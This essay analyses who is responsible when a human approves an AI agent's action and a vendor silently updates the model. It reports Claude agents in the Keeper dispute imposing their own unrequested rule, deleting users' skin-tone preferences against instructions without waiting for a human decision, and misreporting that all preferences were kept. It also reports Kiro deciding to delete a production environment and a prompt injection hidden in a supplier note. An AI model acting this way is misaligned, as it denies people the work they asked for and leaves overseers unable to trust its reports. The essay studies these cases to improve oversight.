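# Responsibility when an AI agent proposes and a human approves, and when the vendor changes the model without notice

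## How an approval workflow works and what "responsible" means

In an approval workflow, one party prepares an action and a person accepts or rejects it before it takes effect. Accounts departments have long handled payments this way. Increasingly, an AI agent prepares the action. An agent is software built on an AI model that plans steps and acts through tools such as email, payment systems or code repositories. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* divides an agent into a model, a set of tools and written instructions, and gives refund approval in customer service as an example of work that suits an agent. The guide also advises companies to have a person oversee large refunds, other payments and order cancellations until they are confident in the agent.

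If an approved action causes harm, it is hard to say who is responsible, because several parties contributed to the action and "responsible" has several meanings, which may apply to different parties.

In an invented example, an online retailer uses a refund agent that runs on a model hosted by another company, which the retailer reaches over the internet. When a customer writes in, the agent reads the message and the order history and proposes what to do, and a clerk approves or rejects the proposal. The clerk reviews 300 proposals a day. Of these, 1% are wrong, and the clerk catches 60% of the wrong ones.

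### The parties and what each controls

The vendor runs the underlying model and sells access to it. It controls how the model behaves in general and when a new version replaces an old one. The integrator builds the agent product on top of the model, writing the code that connects it to the refund system and designing the screen the clerk uses. Sometimes the vendor or the deployer is also the integrator. The deployer, here the retailer, uses the agent in its business and decides which accounts and records the agent can reach, which actions need a person's approval, and how many proposals each clerk must handle. The approver, here the clerk, can only accept or reject the proposal on the screen, in whatever time the queue allows. The person harmed, perhaps a customer whose money was sent to the wrong place, controls none of this.

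Executives quoted in *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, from the trade publication ITPro, put the main responsibility on the deployer because it grants the agent access to its systems. Jerry Caviston, chief executive of the software company Archive360, accepts that a provider may share responsibility for a defect, but says that a company cannot connect an agent to its systems and then blame the vendor. Most of the people quoted work for firms that sell software to deployers, so they have little to lose by taking this view, but they are right that the deployer controls the agent's access.

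*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), on agents in small and medium-sized companies, predicts that clerks will become "process reviewers" who handle exceptions, quality and approval. It also warns against designs that leave them "formally responsible but practically powerless".

### One refund from instruction to record

Every refund begins with the retailer's standing instructions to the agent, such as its returns policy and a maximum refund amount, followed by a customer's request, such as a message saying that a kettle arrived broken.

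The agent plans in a loop. The model picks a tool, reads the result and picks the next tool until it has what it needs. For a refund, it opens the order, checks the delivery record and compares the claim with the policy. Steps that only read information seldom need approval. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which agents inspect logs and documentation freely. In the middle of the system's three settings, they need the user's approval only to submit a job or to change something outside the user's own project folders. So by the time a proposal reaches the refund clerk, the agent has done most of the work without the clerk seeing it.

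The proposal is a request to run one tool with particular values, such as refunding €40 on a given order to a given card. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how the company's own toolkit handles such a request. The software records an interruption and saves the state of the run instead of running the tool. The deployer's application shows the request to a person and can store the saved state until that person decides.

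Whether the approver can spot a problem depends largely on what the screen shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the breach, which lies in how the agent made the file.

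The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, each of whom judged six harmless and six unsafe proposals. With a conventional prompt, which briefly described the next step, participants approved 55% of the unsafe proposals. They approved 43% when the screen added the exact details of the action, and 33% when it added the user's original instruction and a full log in time order. A fourth screen combined the facts in the log into one statement of their overall effect, and approvals fell to 24%. That last improvement may be chance, since the estimated range included no effect. Most of the gain came from giving people more information. However, the median decision took 33 seconds with the fourth screen, compared with 16 with the conventional prompt, and approvals of harmless proposals fell from 92% to 86%. Results from volunteers in a 20-minute session also may not apply to clerks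 working through a queue. Still, the screen's design evidently determines much of what an approver can know. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, likewise recommends showing the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences, because reviewing the action alone becomes a formality.

The clerk now approves or rejects the action. This yes-or-no choice is the minimum, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval mechanisms in research systems and commercial products. Some products add a warning or stricter confirmation. If nobody responds in time, AWS advises a safe default, which usually means blocking the action.

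After a person approves the refund, the run resumes from its saved state and the refund tool sends the money. The software can execute a different action from the one the person approved, so Hossain and colleagues tie each approval to the exact details the person reviewed and require a new check if those details change.

The last step is keeping a record. AWS tells deployers to log who reviewed the request, when the notification went out, when the answer came back, the operation, the decision and any escalation. The list does not include the version of the model that produced the proposal, which an investigator would need if they later suspected that the model had changed.

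### Approving, monitoring and setting limits

A deployer can have a person approve each action, let the agent act at once while a person watches and can step in, or set limits in advance and leave individual actions alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) calls these three positions "in", "on" and "over" the loop, and pairs each with a typical failure. One of these failures is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough.

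| Human involvement | What it would mean for the refund agent | How it tends to fail, after Darapaneni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The clerk accepts or rejects every proposal before money moves | Automation bias; rubber-stamping when volume is high |
| Monitoring with power to intervene | Refunds go out at once; a supervisor watches and can halt the agent | Fading attention; too many alerts |
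| Limits set in advance | The agent pays anything under €50 on its own; a manager reviews totals | Late discovery of gradual change and of harm to individuals |

Real systems mix these approaches. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common filter in which one set of rules blocks dangerous actions, another lets low-risk actions through, and a person reviews the rest. Actions are sorted by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. AWS also allows standing approvals, in which a reviewer approves a pattern of action once and later actions that match it proceed without a prompt. AWS says each standing approval should be limited to a specific command or resource and should be revocable. A standing approval for refunds of any size would leave the clerk with no refunds to review.

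Scales of this kind are old, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their "approver" has less to do than the refund clerk, since the agent consults that person only in risky situations specified beforehand. More usefully, they argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from ability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before each step, or let a weak one run alone on a simple task. So somebody chose the level of supervision under which a harm occurred, and an inquiry can ask that person to defend the choice.

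### Four senses of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story about a reckless sea captain who lost his ship. In the story, as the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) recounts it, Hart uses the word "responsibility" for the cause of the loss, the captain's incompetence, his duties and his liability. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on Hart's distinctions. Four senses of the word matter for an approved action.

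Someone can be responsible in the sense of having caused the harm. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. By this definition, many parties can be causes of the same harm, and so can the software.

Being responsible can also mean deserving blame, which requires more than causing the harm. On Porter and colleagues' account, a party deserves blame only if it was a cause, could in practice have acted otherwise, was in a position to foresee the consequences, and fell short of a duty or a general standard of care. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), R. A. Duff gives the example of a child who rushes down a hall and knocks a visitor into a valuable vase. The visitor's fall breaks the vase, but the visitor is not to blame.

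Someone may have the duty to answer for the harm, that is, to explain it. Duff imagines a driver who damages a neighbour's parked car. The neighbour can demand an explanation before knowing whether anyone was at fault. A sudden steering failure in a well-maintained car would clear the driver of blame, but walking off without explaining would still be wrong. Duff assigns this duty to the person who acted. Organisations often assign it to a post as well, and its holder must explain what others did.

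A party may be legally liable for compensation even if it did nothing wrong, as when an employer pays for an employee's negligence. *What's my role?* (2024) holds that a party can be liable in this way even if it did not help cause the harm.

An AI system can be responsible only in the first sense, according to Porter and colleagues. It is not a legal person and cannot choose to act differently, so people and organisations must take the blame, give the explanation and make the payment.

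Suppose a customer returns a €900 laptop to the retailer. The agent confuses her with another customer who has the same surname and proposes to pay that customer instead. The screen shows the surname, the amount and the order status, which all look right, so the clerk approves. The customer, short of €900, pays her rent late and her landlord charges a fee. The integrator had known for months that its screen left out first names and had told nobody. The clerk's approval helped cause the loss, since no money would have moved without it, but the clerk could not have seen the mix-up. The integrator deserves the blame. The retailer's head of refunds had no part in the mix-up but has to explain it to the customer as part of the job. The retailer still owes her the €900. Law and contract determine whether it also owes her the fee and whether it can recover either sum from the integrator. If the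 screen had shown both full names, the clerk would deserve some of the blame.

Approving an agent's proposal does not shift all responsibility onto the reviewer. Darapaneni and colleagues discuss a reviewer who approves 300 proposals a day from a loan-servicing agent. They conclude that human review is a control the organisation must operate, and that the organisation remains accountable. They offer this as a proposition because, they write, no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an agent and the agent's reviewer.

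### Silent updates

The discussion so far has assumed that the model stays the same, but a vendor can change a hosted model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change to a deployed AI system that materially affects the behaviour users see, without a disclosure that ties the change to a named version and a date. An undisclosed change to a safety filter can count even if the model itself stays the same. A snapshot is one fixed, identified version of a model, while an alias is a name, such as that of a product family, which the vendor can point to a new version at any time. Pointing an alias to a new version is not in itself a silent update. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek recorded in its changelog that it had upgraded the model behind "deepseek-chat" to V2.5, though customers who didn't read the changelog would have seen the same name as before.

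With ordinary software components, a company can test a new version before deciding whether to adopt it. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out in *Test Before You Deploy* that companies can't rely on this with hosted models, because a model's behaviour can change while its version name and connection stay the same.

The people most exposed are those who approve by habit, including some careful workers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without close review. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, but the pattern makes sense, since a person who has approved thousands of sound proposals comes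 to rely on the agent's record instead of checking each new one. If the vendor then changes the model without notice, that person is relying on the record of a different system.

One night the vendor makes such an update to the retailer's agent. The next morning the clerk sees the same screen and agent name and has the usual 300 proposals to clear, but 4% of them are now wrong.

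## What a human approver can and cannot catch

To catch a wrong proposal, an approver needs information that reveals the mistake, the skill to recognise it, time to check, and the authority to refuse. The refund clerk was short of some of these even before the vendor's update. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that itself needs testing, because automation bias, workload, incomplete information or a badly placed approval step can weaken it.

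### The clerk's day before the update

The clerk has eight hours to review 300 proposals, or 96 seconds each. Three of the 300 are wrong. With a 60% catch rate, the clerk stops an average of 1.8 wrong refunds a day and approves the other 1.2.

A clerk who approved everything without reading it would still be right 99% of the time. Checking raises that to 99.6%, if the clerk never refuses a correct refund, and the difference is too small to notice from day to day. When the clerk approves a wrong refund, nothing on the screen shows the mistake, and any complaint comes later and may go to a colleague. So the clerk sees plenty of evidence that the agent is reliable and very little that checking is worth the effort.

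The retailer's clerk works about four and a half hours for each wrong refund stopped. If a typical mistake costs €40, a day of checking saves €72, probably less than the clerk's daily wages. Checking pays for itself only when the clerk catches an occasional large mistake, such as the €900 laptop, so a manager who looks at ordinary days will be tempted to make the queue longer.

Approval rates are a poor guide to whether the clerk is paying attention. If 1% of the AI's proposals are wrong, a perfect refund clerk would approve 99%. Yet Daria Hvizdalova, head of AI adoption at the software company Make, told ITPro that if people approve 99% of what an AI proposes, the review is probably a rubber stamp. Rejecting nothing for weeks is suspicious, but nine rejections in a five-day week are harder to interpret, because the clerk may have caught all nine wrong proposals or only nine out of fifteen.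 The retailer could find out by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the clerk rejects.

### What the screen leaves out

Going by the timings in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, 96 seconds is enough to read a screen, but checking whether the agent did its work properly takes much longer.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve participants, of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks on the web. In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer, most often because the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, which happened six times. Three participants noticed the estimate, but noticing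 was not enough for them to reach the correct figure. In another task, a participant believed the agent's log, which recorded three items added to a restaurant order, although the basket held only two.

The second study gave participants finished answers to judge, with three different summaries of the agent's work. With a flowchart of the steps, participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong. With a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions, they recognized 65%. The tasks differed from one summary to another, which may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. Participants were not rushing. They spent an average of six and a half to nearly nine minutes per task, depending on the summary, although this included thinking aloud and filling in the answers.

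For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations (Hedges' g). Their accuracy barely changed (0.18), and when they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right (0.85). The study had only twelve participants, so these estimates are imprecise, but the last result should worry anyone who plans to improve approval by redesigning the interface, because a well-organised display may lead people to approve the same mistakes with more confidence.

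Even so, listing assumptions could help the refund clerk catch some errors. In the laptop case, a line stating that the agent had matched the customer by surname alone would have given the clerk a reason to open the order. But someone has to know which assumptions matter before the harm occurs, and a list of every assumption would be too long to read in 96 seconds.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

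Automation bias produces two kinds of error. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises the research in which the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues distinguished them. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the clerk overlooks a customer's earlier refund because the agent raised no warning. In a commission error, a person abandons a correct judgement because the machine's output contradicts it. For example, the clerk correctly thinks a kettle is past its return date but approves the refund because the agent marked the kettle eligible.

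The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of the same bias among people using AI, including in medical diagnosis, and says its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. Some of this bias may not be specific to AI. *Source-Dependent Deference* also cites an experiment in which clinicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The label made no difference to their accuracy.

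Deferring to the agent is also often sensible. Suppose the clerk doubts 60% of the wrong proposals and 5% of the sound ones. That comes to about 17 doubts a day, and the agent is right in about 15 of those cases. A clerk who investigates every doubt will learn that most are unfounded, which makes it easier to dismiss the other two.

People who see too many approval requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue." Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask its user by default before running a command or changing a file.

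The largest experiment on this comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At 96 seconds per proposal, the refund clerk reaches 50 proposals in the first 80 minutes of the day.

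Anthropic gave the same commands to its auto mode, in which an automated check decides whether an action may go ahead. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers had refused only six of the 116 commands it let through, so adding these reviewers to the check would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these figures to support making auto mode the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. The drop over a session is harder to interpret than the overall result, because Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. Still, a catch rate of 13.6% is very low for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous, and it suggests that the 60% assumed for the refund clerk is too high.

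The experiment does not show that software is better than a careful reviewer. In its earlier engineering post, Anthropic reported that the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went further than its user intended. Often the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic advised against replacing careful human review with the check on high-stakes systems, and repeated that advice for production systems when it changed the default. A refund to the wrong customer would be hard for such a check to catch, because it looks exactly like an ordinary refund.

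### How often people approve in practice

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures. An earlier engineering post put the rate at 93%. Most of the commands are harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. Comparing prompts with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

One likely reason is that a plan is easier to judge, because it describes the whole job before the agent starts, while a permission prompt shows one command out of dozens. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, without having found an error. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, found that besides approving individual commands, they set limits in advance, plan jointly with the agent, watch it work and review the results afterwards.

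Many users turn off the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off.

People who approve an agent's actions automatically may still be supervising it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that experienced users approved actions automatically more often than new users but also interrupted the agent more often. According to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki, a website that summarises AI research, automatic approval rose from about 20% of sessions for new users to over 40% for the most experienced, and the rate of interruptions rose from 5% to about 9%. Some experienced users seem to have stopped approving every action and instead watch the agent and step in. This works for a developer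 who can see the agent going wrong and undo the damage, but it works less well for refunds, where the money has gone by the time a supervisor notices.

The automated check also did better than manual approval in data on actual harm, though this evidence is less clear than the experiment. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and users chose which mode to work in, so those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work.

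### When review improves results

Human supervision sometimes helps. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied agents that click through websites containing dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate people into choices such as accepting hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent. Some avoided it without identifying it. But participants also had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its live actions, noticed fewer of the dark patterns, found the work more demanding and felt less in control.

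Reviewers may also do better if fewer harmless requests reach them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent attempts 18 actions over a simulated day, seven of them beyond its assigned task. In one version, a model screened the actions first. It allowed eight and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that exceeded the task. A person who sees only those ten has good reason to read carefully, since 70% of them exceed the task, compared with 39% of the full set.

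The same approach could change the refund clerk's job. If a filter sent the clerk only 30 of the 300 proposals, including all three wrong ones, one in ten of those 30 would be wrong. The clerk would have 16 minutes for each, long enough to open the order and check the name. But any wrong refund the filter missed would be paid without a person seeing it, so the retailer would also need to check a sample of the refunds the filter didn't send to the clerk.

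### The missing preferences at Keeper

Filtering and better screens depend on a person eventually looking at the right thing. That is less likely when an agent works for weeks and writes its own progress reports. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a test of whether monitors can find important choices that an agent never pointed out to its user, including departures from instructions. A dispute at the matchmaking company Keeper shows why such choices are hard to catch.

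On 27 November 2026 Keeper's chief executive, Jake Kozloski, accused Anthropic's Claude of secretly removing members' skin-tone preferences from the code that models attraction. According to his timeline in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026), Keeper's machine-learning lead asked Claude on 20 October to keep every stated preference about looks unless it reduced accuracy, and Claude agreed. Within about an hour and a half, helper agents had labelled ethnicity a protected trait, set it aside and excluded skin tone as well.

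Two days later, Claude told an engineer that members' skin-tone preferences would stay. Its review agent then concluded that a human should decide. The agent repairing the code deleted the preferences anyway, and Claude reported that it had fixed "two real problems". An update for the company's leadership that day mentioned ethnicity but not skin tone. On 19 November, Claude drafted a message telling the machine-learning lead that every preference had been included.

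Keeper says about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. The code discarded a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone, so a member who had asked for light skin and blue eyes lost both.

Kozloski said that no person had read every line of the change, only an automated bot. Keeper was releasing about a million lines of code a week. Assuming a reviewer can read 500 lines an hour, reading all of it would take 50 people working full time.

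People also disagreed about whether Claude had acted "silently". Crémieux, one of two people Kozloski invited to check the logs, pointed out that Claude had told the engineer that the fix "drops those preferences" and that the deletion appeared in one line of the summary accompanying the code for review. Kozloski dismissed this as semantics, because nobody had requested the rule and it contradicted Claude's instructions. Edwin Arbus replied for Anthropic that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work". He blamed "overcaution", in which the model becomes too attached to rules it has made for itself during long tasks. Mint reports that he acknowledged similar behaviour in several models, including Claude Opus 5.5, which Keeper's records list as a co-author of the change.

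The evidence of deliberate sabotage is weak. Almost all of it comes from Keeper, and Kozloski had asked a competitor's model, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, to look specifically for sabotage and also to summarise the timeline. The evidence that review failed is much stronger, and it does not depend on why Claude made the change. Someone who relied on the leadership update could not have known about the deletion, and someone reading the review summary would have had to notice one line and remember that it contradicted an instruction. The review agent concluded that a person should decide, but the work continued without a person's decision.

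### Authority to refuse and the Kiro outage

An approver who spots a problem must also be able to stop the action. Donna Wilczek, chief product and technology officer at the software company Basware, told ITPro that employees with a long queue and little explanation will "just click through". For example, if the refund clerk spent ten minutes on each of the 17 proposals they doubted that day, they would have about 66 seconds for each of the others. A retailer that lets the clerk refuse but still expects 300 decisions a day discourages refusals. Several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study also wanted to be able to suggest an alternative, not just accept or reject.

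In an outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, the approval step was missing. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, that one AWS system had been down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

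Amazon published a reply denying that AI had caused the interruption. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or with manual work. The incident affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports the newspaper's claims alongside Amazon's comments that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

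Employees also told the Financial Times that another Amazon tool, Q Developer, had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon first said that both incidents were user error and that the earlier one had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its published reply, Amazon then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

Amazon's and the employees' accounts of the December outage differ less than they seem to. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved, and both accounts describe an engineer with too much access. Amazon says a person could have caused the same damage by hand, but Kiro's choice still matters because, by the employees' account, the agent decided to delete the environment. Calling the outage "user error" also leaves open who set the permissions. If it was someone other than the engineer, blaming the engineer would come close to what the researcher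 Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to production systems, the ones customers use. A second engineer might well have stopped a request to delete a live environment, which is far easier to notice than one deleted preference in a million lines of code. But 86% of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command, so the new review's effectiveness will depend heavily on how many requests Amazon sends each reviewer.

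## Moral responsibility and blame for an approved action

An engineer who approves a request to delete a live system has helped cause the outage. Whether the engineer also deserves blame depends mostly on control and knowledge, the two conditions philosophers have argued about most. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) writes that a person is responsible for an action only if they know the facts surrounding it and can freely choose between suitable alternatives in light of those facts.

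### Control and knowledge at the moment of approval

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that being able to stop a process is not enough for meaningful control. A person "in the loop" can have that power, yet have no influence over the parts of the process that matter most, or lack the information to use the power they have. The refund clerk is in that position, able to stop a payment by clicking "reject" but with no control over the screen or the queue.

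They adapt a stricter test from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. The process behind a person's decision must let them recognise strong reasons for or against an action and respond to those reasons in a wide enough range of situations. The process must also be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing. The test therefore depends partly on what the clerk would have done if the facts had been different. A clerk who reads each proposal, and would have refused the laptop refund if the screen had shown two different first names, passes the test, but one who clicks "approve" by reflex in the fourth hour, whatever the screen shows, does not.

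The inattentive clerk had less control than the attentive one and so seems to deserve less blame, which is an awkward result. Philosophers usually avoid this conclusion by asking how the clerk came to click by reflex.

The clerk did not know that the laptop refund was going to the wrong customer, but did know that about one proposal in a hundred is wrong. Matthias gives little weight to knowledge of that kind. He writes that a figure of 97% of lifts running close to their best performance does not guarantee against errors, and so does not settle who is responsible for one. He is right about any single refund, since a 1% error rate gives the clerk no reason to refuse that refund rather than another, but the rate does give the clerk a reason to check. Ignorance is therefore a good excuse if the clerk checked and found nothing, but a poor one if the clerk skipped past a visible mismatch.

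| What happened with the laptop refund | Control | Knowledge | Blame for the click |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen showed only a surname; the clerk read it and approved | Yes, over this decision | No, and the screen gave no clue | None |
| The screen showed two different first names; the clerk approved by reflex | Only the power to stop the payment | Could easily have known | Depends on how the reflex developed |
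| The clerk saw the mismatch and approved to keep up with the queue | Yes, under pressure | Yes | Some, shared with whoever set the queue |

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

A drunk driver who causes a crash may be incapable of driving safely at that moment, but still deserves blame for choosing to drink while knowing they would drive. Philosophers call this tracing. Tracing can also clear a person of blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that the driver is not responsible if somebody else tampered with the brakes or drugged the driver's tea.

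Approvers can resemble either driver. A developer who clicks "don't ask again" for shell commands, or a clerk who decides to approve everything unread, has chosen to stop reviewing with a fair idea of what could go wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare this kind of choice to settling an important matter by tossing a coin, because the person knows the method is random and cannot blame the coin afterwards. A clerk whose attention fades because the employer sends 300 proposals a day is closer to the driver with the drugged tea, although the clerk can at least notice the loss of attention.

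Van den Hoven had earlier argued that pilots who fly with collision-avoidance systems must check in advance whether the cockpit will allow them to do what they ought to do in an emergency, or have someone else check. A pilot who skips this check and later finds that the system prevents the right manoeuvre may be responsible for the collision. For the clerk, the equivalent is to ask in the first week what the agent does when two customers share a surname. But pilots depend on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed, responsibility may lie with that person instead. The two philosophers add that designers must not make the user's check unduly difficult.

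Accepting an impossible workload is a less clear case. Tracing only works if the person had control and knowledge at the earlier time. The clerk may well have known that 96 seconds was too short, but had little control if the alternative was losing the job. The philosopher Frances Kamm discusses a story in which a captain tells a visitor, Jim, to pick one prisoner for execution, or the captain will have all of them shot. She traces responsibility to the captain, who created the choice. A manager who tells a clerk to check every order properly and clear 300 a day puts the clerk in a much milder version of Jim's position. Complaining is a smaller sacrifice than resigning, so a clerk who said nothing did less than they could. If the clerk complained and the manager kept the quota, there is little left to blame the clerk for.

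Tracing is hard to apply to habits because they form gradually. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused dangerous commands less often later in a session, but probably few of them decided at some point to stop reading. A defender of tracing could reply that no single decision is necessary, because reviewers can slow down or tell someone each time they notice that they are approving without reading. This reply does not cover reviewers who don't notice.

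### Whether a harm can be nobody's fault

If the approver has an excuse, perhaps everyone else has one too. Matthias argues that this happens with machines that learn. The operating manual for an ordinary machine describes how it will behave, and so control passes from the maker to the operator. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is. A learning machine has no fixed set of behaviours for a manual to describe. Matthias imagines a lift that has adapted to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. Neither the manufacturer nor the building's owner could have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Society can either stop using such machines, which Matthias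 thinks is unrealistic, or face what he calls a responsibility gap.

Matthias rejects having a person approve each action as a way to close the gap. In a footnote, he discusses a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, where a human expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He calls this the "trivial solution" and objects that the machine is for places that have no expert. If every machine could have an expert, he says, nobody would need the machine.

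That last step is too hasty. Checking a refund usually takes much less time than preparing one, so a retailer can save money by having an agent prepare refunds and a clerk check them. But checking is quick because the clerk relies on work the agent has already done. Matthias also says supervision can be impossible for economic reasons, or because the machine has information its operator lacks, and both problems apply to the clerk, who has only 96 seconds and a surname to go on. A clerk who repeated all the agent's work would know enough to deserve blame for a mistake, but the retailer would save almost nothing.

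A better objection is that somebody decided to put an unpredictable machine to work. Matthias partly accepts this. He writes that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but he separates that from responsibility for what the lift did on a particular day. For approved actions, responsibility for the decision to use the system is often the important kind. At 1.2 missed errors a day, a clerk who performs exactly as expected will approve about 264 wrong refunds in a year of 220 working days. The clerk cannot know which refunds are wrong, but the retailer can estimate the total in advance and decide whether to accept it. A manager can also use that estimate to set the length of the queue.

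The lift in Matthias's example changed itself, but people working for the vendor decided to change the hosted model behind the refund agent, so somebody did have control over that change.

### Blaming the nearest person

People rarely conclude that an accident was nobody's fault. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, found that they tend to blame the nearest operator. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

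One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators misread the situation and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Newspapers reported human error, but the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator. Operators had to infer its level from a tank that stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident, and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

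The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, followed a similar pattern. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane tilted so steeply that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot began to correct the angle, the warning restarted. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could freeze and had begun to replace them. For decades, US aviation rules have made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, even as software took over most of the flying.

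A feature that Tesla proposed in 2015 is the closest of Elish's examples to an approval workflow. A car driving itself would change lanes only after the driver approved the move by clicking the turn signal. The click takes a moment, and afterwards people can point to it as a human decision. An approval log likewise records the refund clerk's decision, and the clerk's name is the first one an investigator finds in it.

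Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that this was partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had found the manufacturer at fault, and partly because the technicians could not see the malfunction. By that reasoning, a clerk whose screen looked normal is less likely to be blamed than one whose screen showed a small oddity, even if neither had time to investigate.

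Elish's argument holds even if these operators made mistakes, because an operator can be partly at fault and still take far more blame than their control over the system justifies. She agrees that the staff at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. In her other main case, the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, a police report suggested that the safety driver had been streaming a television show. Calling someone a moral crumple zone therefore requires an independent judgment of how much blame they deserve, based on the conditions of control and knowledge.

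### Designing a system that someone controls

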